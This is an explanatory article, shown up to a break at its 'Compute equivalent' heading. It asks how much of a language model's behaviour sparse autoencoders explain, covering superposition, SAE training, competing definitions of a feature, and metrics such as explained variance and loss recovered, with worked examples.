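# How much of a language model's behaviour sparse autoencoders can explain, and what share would count as success

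## Sparse autoencoders and the question of how much they explain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a list of thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that a person can say what each part represents, such as text in Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by studying the computation inside it. In practice, the sum does not fully match the original activity, and researchers disagree about how much of a model the nameable parts account for and how much they would have to account for to call the model explained.

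Such tools are needed because developers design the procedure by which a language model learns, but not what it learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the resulting distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the lists a little. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early SAE work, an activation between layers has 512 numbers. It can be pictured as an arrow in a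 space of 512 dimensions, and most discussion of "features" is about directions in such a space.

Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

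This running total is called the residual stream. *Tracr* (2023), a paper on transformers compiled from readable programs, compares it to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

Inside the MLP, the model multiplies the incoming list by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple function to each entry separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In the plainest design the function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for entries of this sort, because applying a function to each entry separately gives individual entries a special status. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate its whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of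 weights, and the model would behave identically even though every entry would mean something different. So there is at least a reason to try reading an MLP one neuron at a time, and much less reason to try it with the residual stream.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

The attempt went well in places. Some neurons in image models respond to curves, or to one colour. Many others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things with no visible connection. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells an observer very little. Attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, show the same trouble, according to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025),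 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that collects the views of some thirty researchers. (In 2026 some researchers argued that neurons are readable after all.)

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. Features whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere with each other. If two feature directions of length one have an inner product of 0.1, then when the first feature is present at strength 3, the second will seem to be present at strength 0.3. Such errors accumulate when both features are common, but rare features seldom occur together, and a ReLU with a small negative offset can filter out a stray 0.3. Superposition is therefore most useful when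 features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, as many features of language are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the model stored extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute absolute values for more than 40 of 100 sparse inputs, so networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real models.

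There is suggestive evidence of superposition in real models. Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron that best tracked Arabic script in their model and found one that responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages can share a neuron with little interference because a passage is rarely in two languages at once. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as a counterexample from the same group shows. In it, a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition.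 Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis, and add that dictionary methods such as SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set, and the task is to recover both the directions and their strengths in each activation. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists were applying it to natural images in the 1990s. The problem is tractable only because nearly all the strengths should be zero. Without that constraint, solving for 4,096 strengths from 512 numbers, for example, would have no unique solution.

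Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and save the activations from one place in the model. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used only 5 to 50 million, mainly from the residual streams of two Pythia models, which kept a training run under an hour on a single graphics processor.

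The SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation. Its entries are latents. (Sharkey and colleagues note that many authors prefer this word because "feature" has come to mean several different things.) Each latent has a direction and, on any given token, a strength. The encoder computes the strengths. For latent *i* it takes the inner product of the activation *x* with a learned list of weights *wᵢ*, adds a learned offset *cᵢ*, and applies a ReLU:

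*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *x* + *cᵢ*)

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its strength, together with a constant vector *b*, to give the reconstruction *x̂*:

*x̂* = *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over the saved activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, and training by small adjustments needs a quantity that changes gradually, as the sum does. Designers also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its strengths and double all its directions,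 which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Another design drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder to save compute, but also because a cleverer algorithm might recover structure that the language model itself cannot use. Recovering sparse strengths exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the model is certainly not doing it. An SAE encoder is about as powerful as one MLP layer, so the model could plausibly find whatever the encoder finds.

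The loss compares only *x* with *x̂*, so the SAE gets no information about what the language model does next with the activation. It may devote latents to patterns in the text that the model never uses, and it may leave out a small component that the next token depends on.

### A reconstruction by hand

A toy example has an activation with three entries, *x* = (1.3, 2.0, 1.0), and a dictionary of four latents. Latent 1 fires on legal language and latent 2 on the ends of sentences. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in Cunningham and colleagues' work, and *b* is zero.

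| Latent | Direction | Inner product with *x* | Offset | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.38 | −0.38 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.44 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0 |

Latent 2 has an inner product of 2 with the activation and ends up with a strength of only 1. Most of the difference is interference: its direction overlaps with that of latent 1, and the offset takes the excess away. The decoder now computes

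2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)

which leaves an error vector of (0.1, −0.2, 0.2). An interpreter would read the activation as "legal language, strongly, and the end of a sentence", plus a remainder with no name. The squared length of the remainder is 0.09, against 6.69 for the activation itself. Ratios of roughly this kind, taken over many activations, lie behind the measure called explained variance.

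The size of the remainder depends partly on the researcher's choice of the penalty weight λ. Switching on latent 4 at a strength of 0.1 would cut the squared error from 0.09 to 0.08 and add 0.1λ to the penalty, which lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.1. Setting λ at 0.2 therefore leaves a larger remainder than setting it at 0.01, but fewer active latents to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't label its latents, so to find out what one stands for, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. A dictionary has far too many latents for people to go through, so researchers often have a language model write each description and then test whether it predicts the latent's activity on other text. This is called automated interpretation.

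### The programme of 2023

The groups that introduced SAEs to language models saw the dictionary as a first step. Bricken and colleagues argued that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with a model's width, so nobody can search all of it, and people have to understand the model through parts that make sense separately. They set three criteria for a good set of parts: we can say when each part is active, we can say what each does to later computation, and together the parts account for a significant portion of what the MLP layer does. The third criterion made the explained share a condition of success from the start.

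Researchers planned to identify features first and then circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a behaviour, such as closing a bracket that an earlier token opened. Bricken and colleagues described the features as a starting point for working out circuits and understanding models at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues, who had worked in parallel, wrote of an eventual "end-to-end understanding of how a model computes its outputs".

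Both papers were motivated by an ambition from safety research that Elhage and colleagues had spelled out the year before. If researchers could list every feature of a model, they could make statements about all of them. A useful statement would be that none of the features concerned with deception takes part in certain circuits. Researchers could not expect to show that a model has no such features, since any model that represents the world has to represent deceit. Cunningham and colleagues called this goal, "enumerative safety", an ambitious dream and hoped that SAEs were a step towards it.

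The Anthropic group expected the obstacles to be largely ones of scale. An SAE with a hundred latents per neuron, on an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model under study. The group was still optimistic, and thought that much of the field's agenda would now depend on the kind of engineering that large laboratories are good at. But engineering would not remove the need for someone, or another AI system, to assemble a vast number of small findings into an account of the whole model, even with a complete dictionary. That step was still a problem two years later. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) named the spurious connections that superposition produces between features as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's output on a single example to reasoning about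 the model in general.

### A share of what, in which units, and enough for what

We can't say how much an SAE explains until we specify what it is supposed to explain. In the worked example, that was one activation, at one layer, on one token. We could instead measure how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, or how much of a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request, we can trace to named latents. These measures can disagree, because even a short error vector may point in a direction that the output depends on. Sharkey and colleagues raise a more basic objection. SAEs decompose activations, but the mechanisms that produce the activations are in the weights, so even a perfect reconstruction would describe what the mechanisms act on and not yet the mechanisms themselves.

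The units matter as much, since reconstruction alone is easy to get. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary made ever larger and sparser ends up with one latent for every data point. It would reproduce its training data without error and explain nothing. A share is worth quoting only if someone can describe the parts it counts and there is some reason to think the model uses them too. Both conditions depend on how a feature is defined, and the field has not agreed on a definition.

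How much of a model's behaviour sparse autoencoders need to explain depends on what the explanation is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, a modest share may be enough. Someone who wants a warning whenever a model processes a certain kind of request may need only one reliable latent. Enumerative safety requires far more. To conclude that a model has no circuit for deception, one has to know what is in the part of the model that the latents leave out, however small, because the circuit could be there.

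## What counts as a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for at least seven different things, and a model can be fully explained under one definition but hardly at all under another. A figure for the explained share therefore means little until we know which definition it is based on.

### Functions, names and neurons

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature in 2022. The broadest counts any function of the input, including "this token is a weekday" and "the number of letters in this token, times seven". On that definition, every model is already 100% explained, because each number in an activation is a function of the text so far. They wanted a narrower definition because the properties they had seen neurons respond to seemed more fundamental than most functions. For example, *cat* and *car* seem like two features, while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of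 them, even though it is also a function of the input.

One could instead count a property as a feature only if people understand it. A model would then be 100% explained once someone had correctly named everything that its activity represents. But the share explained would depend on what people understand as well as on the model. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it had discovered an important chemical structure that no chemist yet understood, the structure would not count as a feature. It would become one once chemists understood it, even if the network had not changed.

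Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with another definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because they appear reliably in capable vision models. The definition allows for features that nobody understands, and "100% explained" would mean that we had found every neuron of a hypothetical larger network that the real one approximates. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular, and they thought it too early to settle on any definition. This one is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how large the network must be, and a larger network might learn different things from the one being studied.

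### Directions, latents and units that the model uses

Most work on SAEs relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) states it as the claim that the intermediate layers of language models store features linearly, which leaves open what a feature is. The paper traces the evidence back to early work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In a famous example, taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen".

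In Elhage and colleagues' version, each feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Only this sum has to be linear, so the strengths can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways. They expected models to work this way partly because linear functions make up most of a network's computation. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to recover.

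If a feature is just a direction, however, complete explanations are easy to get. Any 512 linearly independent directions can reproduce every activation of 512 numbers exactly, and the individual entries of the activation already provide such a set. Picking out the right directions requires a further criterion, and SAEs use sparsity. *Methodological disaster zone* calls each column of an SAE's decoder, which is the direction of one latent, a "candidate feature direction". It is only a candidate because a direction can help keep the reconstruction sparse without matching anything in the model.

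A stricter definition also requires that the model use the feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts some concept and is causally relevant to it, so that raising or suppressing the feature changes the behaviour associated with the concept. They count any reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts as a concept, even if no human language has a name for it. Explaining 100% of a model in this sense would mean accounting for every effect that its activations have on its output, so that altering whatever was left over would not change what the model does. Barez and colleagues warn that one successful intervention falls well short of this. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other places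 and forms.

The explained share depends on which of these definitions is used. If every latent is a feature by definition, the features explain whatever the SAE reconstructs, and researchers can raise the figure by adding latents or lowering the sparsity penalty. If a feature has to be nameable, or has to affect the model's output, researchers must test which latents qualify, and the share may be low. Suppose an SAE reproduces 90% of the variation in a layer's activations, and the latents responsible for about two thirds of this have descriptions that stay accurate on new text. The share is 90% if all latents count and about 60% if only the nameable ones do. It is lower still if features must also affect the output and some of the nameable latents do not.

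### Features with more than one dimension

A feature that is a direction can vary only in strength. Some things a model might track don't fit on a line, such as the day of the week, which is cyclical. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore let a feature have any number of dimensions. They define it as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to points in *d*-dimensional space. The feature is inactive on all other inputs.

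That definition is too broad, because any two ordinary features could be combined and called a two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts *a* and *b* in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), as might be true of the latitude and longitude of place names. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. A feature is irreducible, and so counts as truly multi-dimensional, if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

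Points spread evenly around a circle pass this test. Each point has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), and the coordinates are not independent, because knowing one narrows the other down to two values however we rotate the axes. They also occur together, since both are nonzero at almost every point.

An SAE trained on such a circle can do very well without representing it as one thing. Take a circle of radius one and a dictionary of *n* latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. Let the encoder keep only the strongest latent for each point. If the point lies at an angle φ from the nearest direction, that latent has strength cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. The angle is never more than π/*n* either way, and averaging over it gives

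explained variance = 1 − average of sin² φ = ½ + (*n*/4π) sin(2π/*n*)

When only one latent is active at a time, the explained variance for points on a circle is 81.8% with four latents, 93.6% with seven and 99.2% with twenty. Each latent fires on one arc of the circle. Someone reading the passages on which a latent fires would describe its arc, and none of the twenty descriptions would mention that the arcs form a ring. The dictionary still encodes the ring in the angles between the latents' directions, but no single latent represents it. If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reproduce every point exactly. The explained variance is then 100%, and each latent fires on half the circle.

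Suppose that the circle stands for time within the week. The number of features it contains depends entirely on the definition.

| Definition of a feature | Features in the circle |
|---|---|
| Any function of the input | No limit: the angle, its cosine, whether it is below 90°, and so on |
| A property that people can name | One ("time of the week") or seven ("Monday", "Tuesday" and so on) |
| Whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron | Unknown |
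| A direction in activation space | Two, if we want axes; no limit, if every point's direction counts |
| An SAE latent | Four, seven or twenty, as the researcher chooses |
| An irreducible feature of any dimension | One |
| A unit that later computation uses | One if later layers use the angle, seven if they treat each day separately, none if they ignore it |

### Circles in real models

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find circles of this kind in language models. They reasoned that the sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from covering a plane with two latents that are always on together, so it will tend to learn many latents with similar directions. They grouped latents by similarity, switched off the latents outside one group, and looked at the shape of what remained. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one group contained the days of the week, in order around a circle. Another contained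 the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. They also scored 1,000 groups automatically for irreducibility, and these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

A clear, nameable shape in a model's activations, such as a circle of weekdays or months, may contribute nothing to the task it seems suited for. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven, and the 144 equivalent questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10.

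For the two models that could do the task, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer followed the angle. They found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" were displaced from Monday towards Tuesday, which there would be no reason to expect if each day had its own separate latent.

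It is much less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable ones and say they don't know why. There may not be many, the others may have more than two dimensions, the method may be too weak, or the researchers may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring groups. The paper's definition is also statistical, so a feature can meet it even if the model doesn't use that feature. In practice, they had to relax the definition into a matter of degree.

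The result prompted a correction from the group that had popularised the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Linearity in this sense requires that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling up. Olah thought the second claim mattered far more, because most existing work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but if features didn't add and scale, it would be "back to the drawing board". A circular feature can still add and scale. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, the direction of the ray represents the day, and the distance along it represents how strongly the day is present. Engels and colleagues agree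 that their circles are linear in this sense.

Allowing multi-dimensional features rescues the hypothesis but makes features harder to count. Olah describes a multi-dimensional feature as something like a continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. No direction within it is special, so counting each direction as a feature would give infinitely many. A complete list of a model's features would therefore have to list shapes instead of directions. Olah also warns against looking only at the few dimensions in which a shape shows up most clearly, because what looks like noise in the others may be essential for telling nearby points apart.

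Curved features also allow a larger SAE to explain more variance without finding any new features in the sense of Engels and colleagues. Suppose that one token in ten has a point on our circle, and that an SAE already has 20 latents there. Another 20 would cut the average squared error per token by about 0.0006, or 0.00003 for each new latent. A latent for an unrelated feature of the same strength, present on one token in 100,000, would cut it by only 0.00001. An SAE trained to reduce error therefore gains more by adding latents to the circle than by learning the rare feature.

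*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies how SAEs scale when features form manifolds, which are curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional relatives. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses a different kind of autoencoder. The title of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows that researchers were still asking that question a year later. Barez and colleagues used the phrase "geometric structure" in their definition partly to allow for manifolds.

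### The strong feature hypothesis

So far we have assumed that a model divides into features of some shape. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith questioned how far it does. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, including SAEs, and wrote in a personal capacity.

The hypothesis in Smith's title combines two claims. One is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all of the features a network uses are directions. The other is that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If both are true, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe the model, and enumerative safety would only require finishing the list. Smith accepts a weak form of the first claim, that some or many features are directions, and thinks the evidence for it is good. But finding many meaningful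 directions does little to show that a model represents everything as directions.

Smith first doubts that the world divides into simple concepts that directions could match. He asks whether "dog" is simple or a compound of the breeds, and whether "dog" and "greyhound" could both be simple. He imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. An SAE with spare capacity could learn all nine combinations instead of the six features. Its catalogue would be longer and more specific, but further from the way the model works. One can reply that this only makes simplicity a matter of degree, and Smith grants that a direction can be much closer to having a single meaning than a neuron is. That is enough for many uses of SAEs, but it doesn't tell us when a catalogue is complete.

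He also argues that a direction may matter to the computation without corresponding to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, and the counter makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Researchers who interpret latents by reading the passages on which they fire would probably not understand such a counter in a model, even if the SAE had captured it perfectly. Smith had seen a milder version of this problem in small Pythia models. In a circuit for relative clauses, some latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but their top-activating passages suggested something more specific. He concludes that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that it may have different uses in different places.

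Smith's most radical argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know things without representing them explicitly. A chess player who pictures the board still has to choose a move on it, which is the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so at some point the player has to choose without consulting another picture. Similarly, a network might move knights correctly by using many small heuristics, with no feature for the rule. Smith calls such knowledge tacit. The chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another partly because it has searched through the moves that could follow. The reason for its choice is spread over the whole search and may not be stored in any one place.

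Smith concedes that he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. He uses the example to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and says tacit knowledge matters for safety because goals and deception could be tacit too. Many animals, for example, act as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though nothing inside them represents that aim.

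The regress shows that some of what a system does must happen without a further representation, but not that anything we care about is tacit in an actual language model. It is also a stronger objection to a catalogue of features alone than to one that includes circuits. As Smith points out, a latent for Arabic script doesn't explain how a model recognises Arabic. The connections that lead into the latent might, and the groups that introduced SAEs had always planned to study those next. Smith replies that circuits may come first, with features as a sort of residue that only some computations leave behind. In that case, an SAE could reproduce nearly all of a model's activations and still leave some of its dispositions largely unexplained.

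One commenter doubted that anyone could use existing techniques to distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features nobody can interpret. Smith replied that a structure that clearly did some job in the model, but could not be expressed in terms of separate directions, would be evidence against the hypothesis. He thought the circles described by Engels and colleagues were already evidence against the one-dimensional version, but that a defender could always avoid such objections by making the definition of a feature vaguer. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title, because the regress had probably always ruled out any version that requires nameable meanings. He found a version without claims about meaning easier to defend, though he was also sceptical of that.

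### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that even if every feature is a direction with a function in the model, we might be unable to find the right directions by studying activations one layer at a time. They distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which give the simplest description of its computation. SAEs look for features of the activations, and Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that these need not match the features of the model.

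Activations contain information about the data that the model never learned. Suppose a model receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will then also lie on a curve, and an SAE will devote latents to its segments, even though the model never learned the relationship. Real text reflects far more regularities of the world than any model can learn, and many of them will remain in the activations.

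The same activations also allow several decompositions, and the SAE's training loss may be lower for the wrong one. Chughtai and Bushnaq take a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. Suppose each colour and each shape contributes a vector of length one, and all four vectors are at right angles. An SAE with latents for blue, red, square and circle reproduces a blue square with two latents of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a latent for each combination needs a single latent of strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both SAEs have four latents and reproduce every activation exactly, so explained variance is 100% either way, but training leads to the combination latents, which don't match how the model uses colour and shape.

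This doesn't always happen, as the authors acknowledged when readers objected. If three features from each of two families are active at once, separate latents need six active entries and combined ones need nine, so sparsity favours the separate latents. But the model may not use the sparser dictionary. Combinations might be more useful for some later step, and the activations of a single layer wouldn't show this.

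Some of the structure in a layer's activations is also just a by-product of computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of ten neurons that approximates *x*² with a weighted sum of ten ReLU functions. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output, and the other nine are by-products. A method that uses only the activations has no basis for picking out the direction that matters. One reader pointed out that it can be recovered from the gradients, which measure how the output changes when each neuron changes. This supports the argument, because gradients contain information that activations lack. In a realistic layer, where tens of thousands of such small computations overlap, the by-products might even look interpretable, because each would be active only when its own computation was.

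Bushnaq says in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations. Later layers may be able to read a feature from an activation even if the activation is not a sum of such features.

If changing a supposed feature changes the model's output in the expected way, the feature isn't just a pattern in the data. Several readers made this point, and it seems right for the curve that the model ignores. Intervening is less useful for telling a feature of the model from a direction that merely lies close to one, since changing either would have much the same effect.

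Another reader thought that the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" hardly mattered. The reader argued that a model doesn't think in English, so interpreters are translating anyway, and that knowing which concepts it represents would already be a great achievement. The authors answered that one could defend individual neurons in the same way, since neurons reproduce the activations perfectly and every feature of the model is some combination of them. The reader replied that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neurons. That is a fair answer if the aim is to know what a model represents. If the aim is to trace how the model reaches its output, a translation that groups things differently from the model may make a simple mechanism look very complicated.

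Chughtai and Bushnaq did not claim a proof, and pointed to the "may" in their title. They recommended giving the decomposition more information about the model, either by training it on several layers together or by training it on activations' later effects. A third option was to decompose the weights directly instead of the activations, which Apollo was then attempting. Some methods of the first two kinds already existed, including transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. They doubted that any public method, in its basic form, could handle all of their examples.

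## Three ways to measure the explained share

Researchers usually score an SAE in one of three ways. Explained variance compares the reconstructions with the original activations. Loss recovered and compute equivalent both measure how much worse the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace the activations, but they use different scales. For one SAE trained on GPT-4 activations, loss recovered is 98.2% but compute equivalent is 10%.

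### Explained variance

Explained variance is one minus the ratio of two averages over many tokens:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x* is an activation, *x̂* its reconstruction and *x̄* the mean of all the activations. The numerator is the SAE's average squared error, and the denominator is the average squared error from always guessing the mean. A perfect SAE scores 100%, one no better than guessing the mean scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. Many papers report the complement instead, called "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalised mean squared error".

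The formula subtracts the mean because otherwise an SAE could score well by outputting the same vector every time. Suppose half of a model's activations were (10, 1) and the other half (10, −1). Each has a squared length of 101, and the mean, (10, 0), accounts for 100 of it. If the formula used plain squared lengths, an SAE that always output the mean would score 99%.

Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how the model uses that direction. Suppose the topic of a passage accounts for 99% of the variance at some layer, and the other 1% reflects whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. An SAE that captured only the topic would still score 99%, but a model running on its reconstructions would confuse "is" and "are".

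An SAE can also lose variance without missing any feature. The sparsity penalty pulls every strength towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. If an SAE found all the right directions but made every strength 30% too low, it would lose about 9% of the variance, since 0.3² = 0.09. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and recomputing their strengths to minimise the error. The strengths went up on average in SAEs trained with the penalty, but not in SAEs that keep only the *k* strongest latents.

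The score also means little without the number of active latents, because a longer description of each activation will usually be a better one. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the error on GPT-4 depends on the number of latents and on *k*. One of its two terms does not depend on the number of latents at all:

exp(−1.32) × *k*^(−0.085)

For *k* = 128 this comes to about 0.18, so if the formula holds far beyond the sizes tested, an SAE of this kind with 128 active latents would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained however large its dictionary. The researchers had not been sure beforehand that such a floor would exist, and the paper suggests unstructured noise as one possible cause.

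The best-known figure for explained variance comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Because "at least 65%" covers all three, we can't tell from it how much the extra latents helped. In the largest SAE, nearly two thirds of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

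Templeton and colleagues' dictionary explained 65% of the variance, but they thought it was quite likely orders of magnitude short of containing all the model's features. They also thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Explained variance can be high even when many features are missing, because rare features contribute so little to it. Suppose a typical token has 100 features present, each with a strength of one and all at right angles. A million further features of the same strength, each present on one token in 10 million, would together add only about 0.1% to the variance, so a dictionary that missed all of them could still explain nearly all the variance.

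### Loss recovered

A language model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. To test an SAE, researchers run text through the model, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compute the average loss again.

The increase in loss is hard to judge by itself, so researchers often compare it with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

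loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with reconstructions is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. The SAE has then recovered (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98% of the loss.

That score is high largely because the baseline loss is 12.0. Zeroing the residual stream leaves the later layers with almost no information, and the model can then do worse than uniform guessing, which over 50,000 tokens would give a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. A milder baseline, such as replacing every activation with the mean, might give a loss of 7.0. The same SAE would then have recovered (7.0 − 2.2) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 96%, which doubles the unrecovered part from 2% to 4%.

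Gao and colleagues object that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score well when the baseline is zeros. In our example, reconstructions that raised the loss from 2.0 to 4.0 would still score 80%, although the model would typically give the right token less than a seventh of the probability it gave before.

Averaging over tokens can also hide changes in behaviour. Suppose that the reconstructions raise the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.4 on one token and lower it from 0.4 to 0.2 on another. The average loss stays the same, so loss recovered is 100%, although the model behaves differently on both tokens. Gao and colleagues also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full sets of predicted probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. This detects changes that cancel out in the average loss, but it is still averaged over tokens.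 If a behaviour that a safety researcher might care about matters on one token in 10,000, and the reconstructions raise the loss there by 5, the average loss rises by 0.0005. In our example, that lowers loss recovered by 0.005 percentage points.

### Compute equivalent

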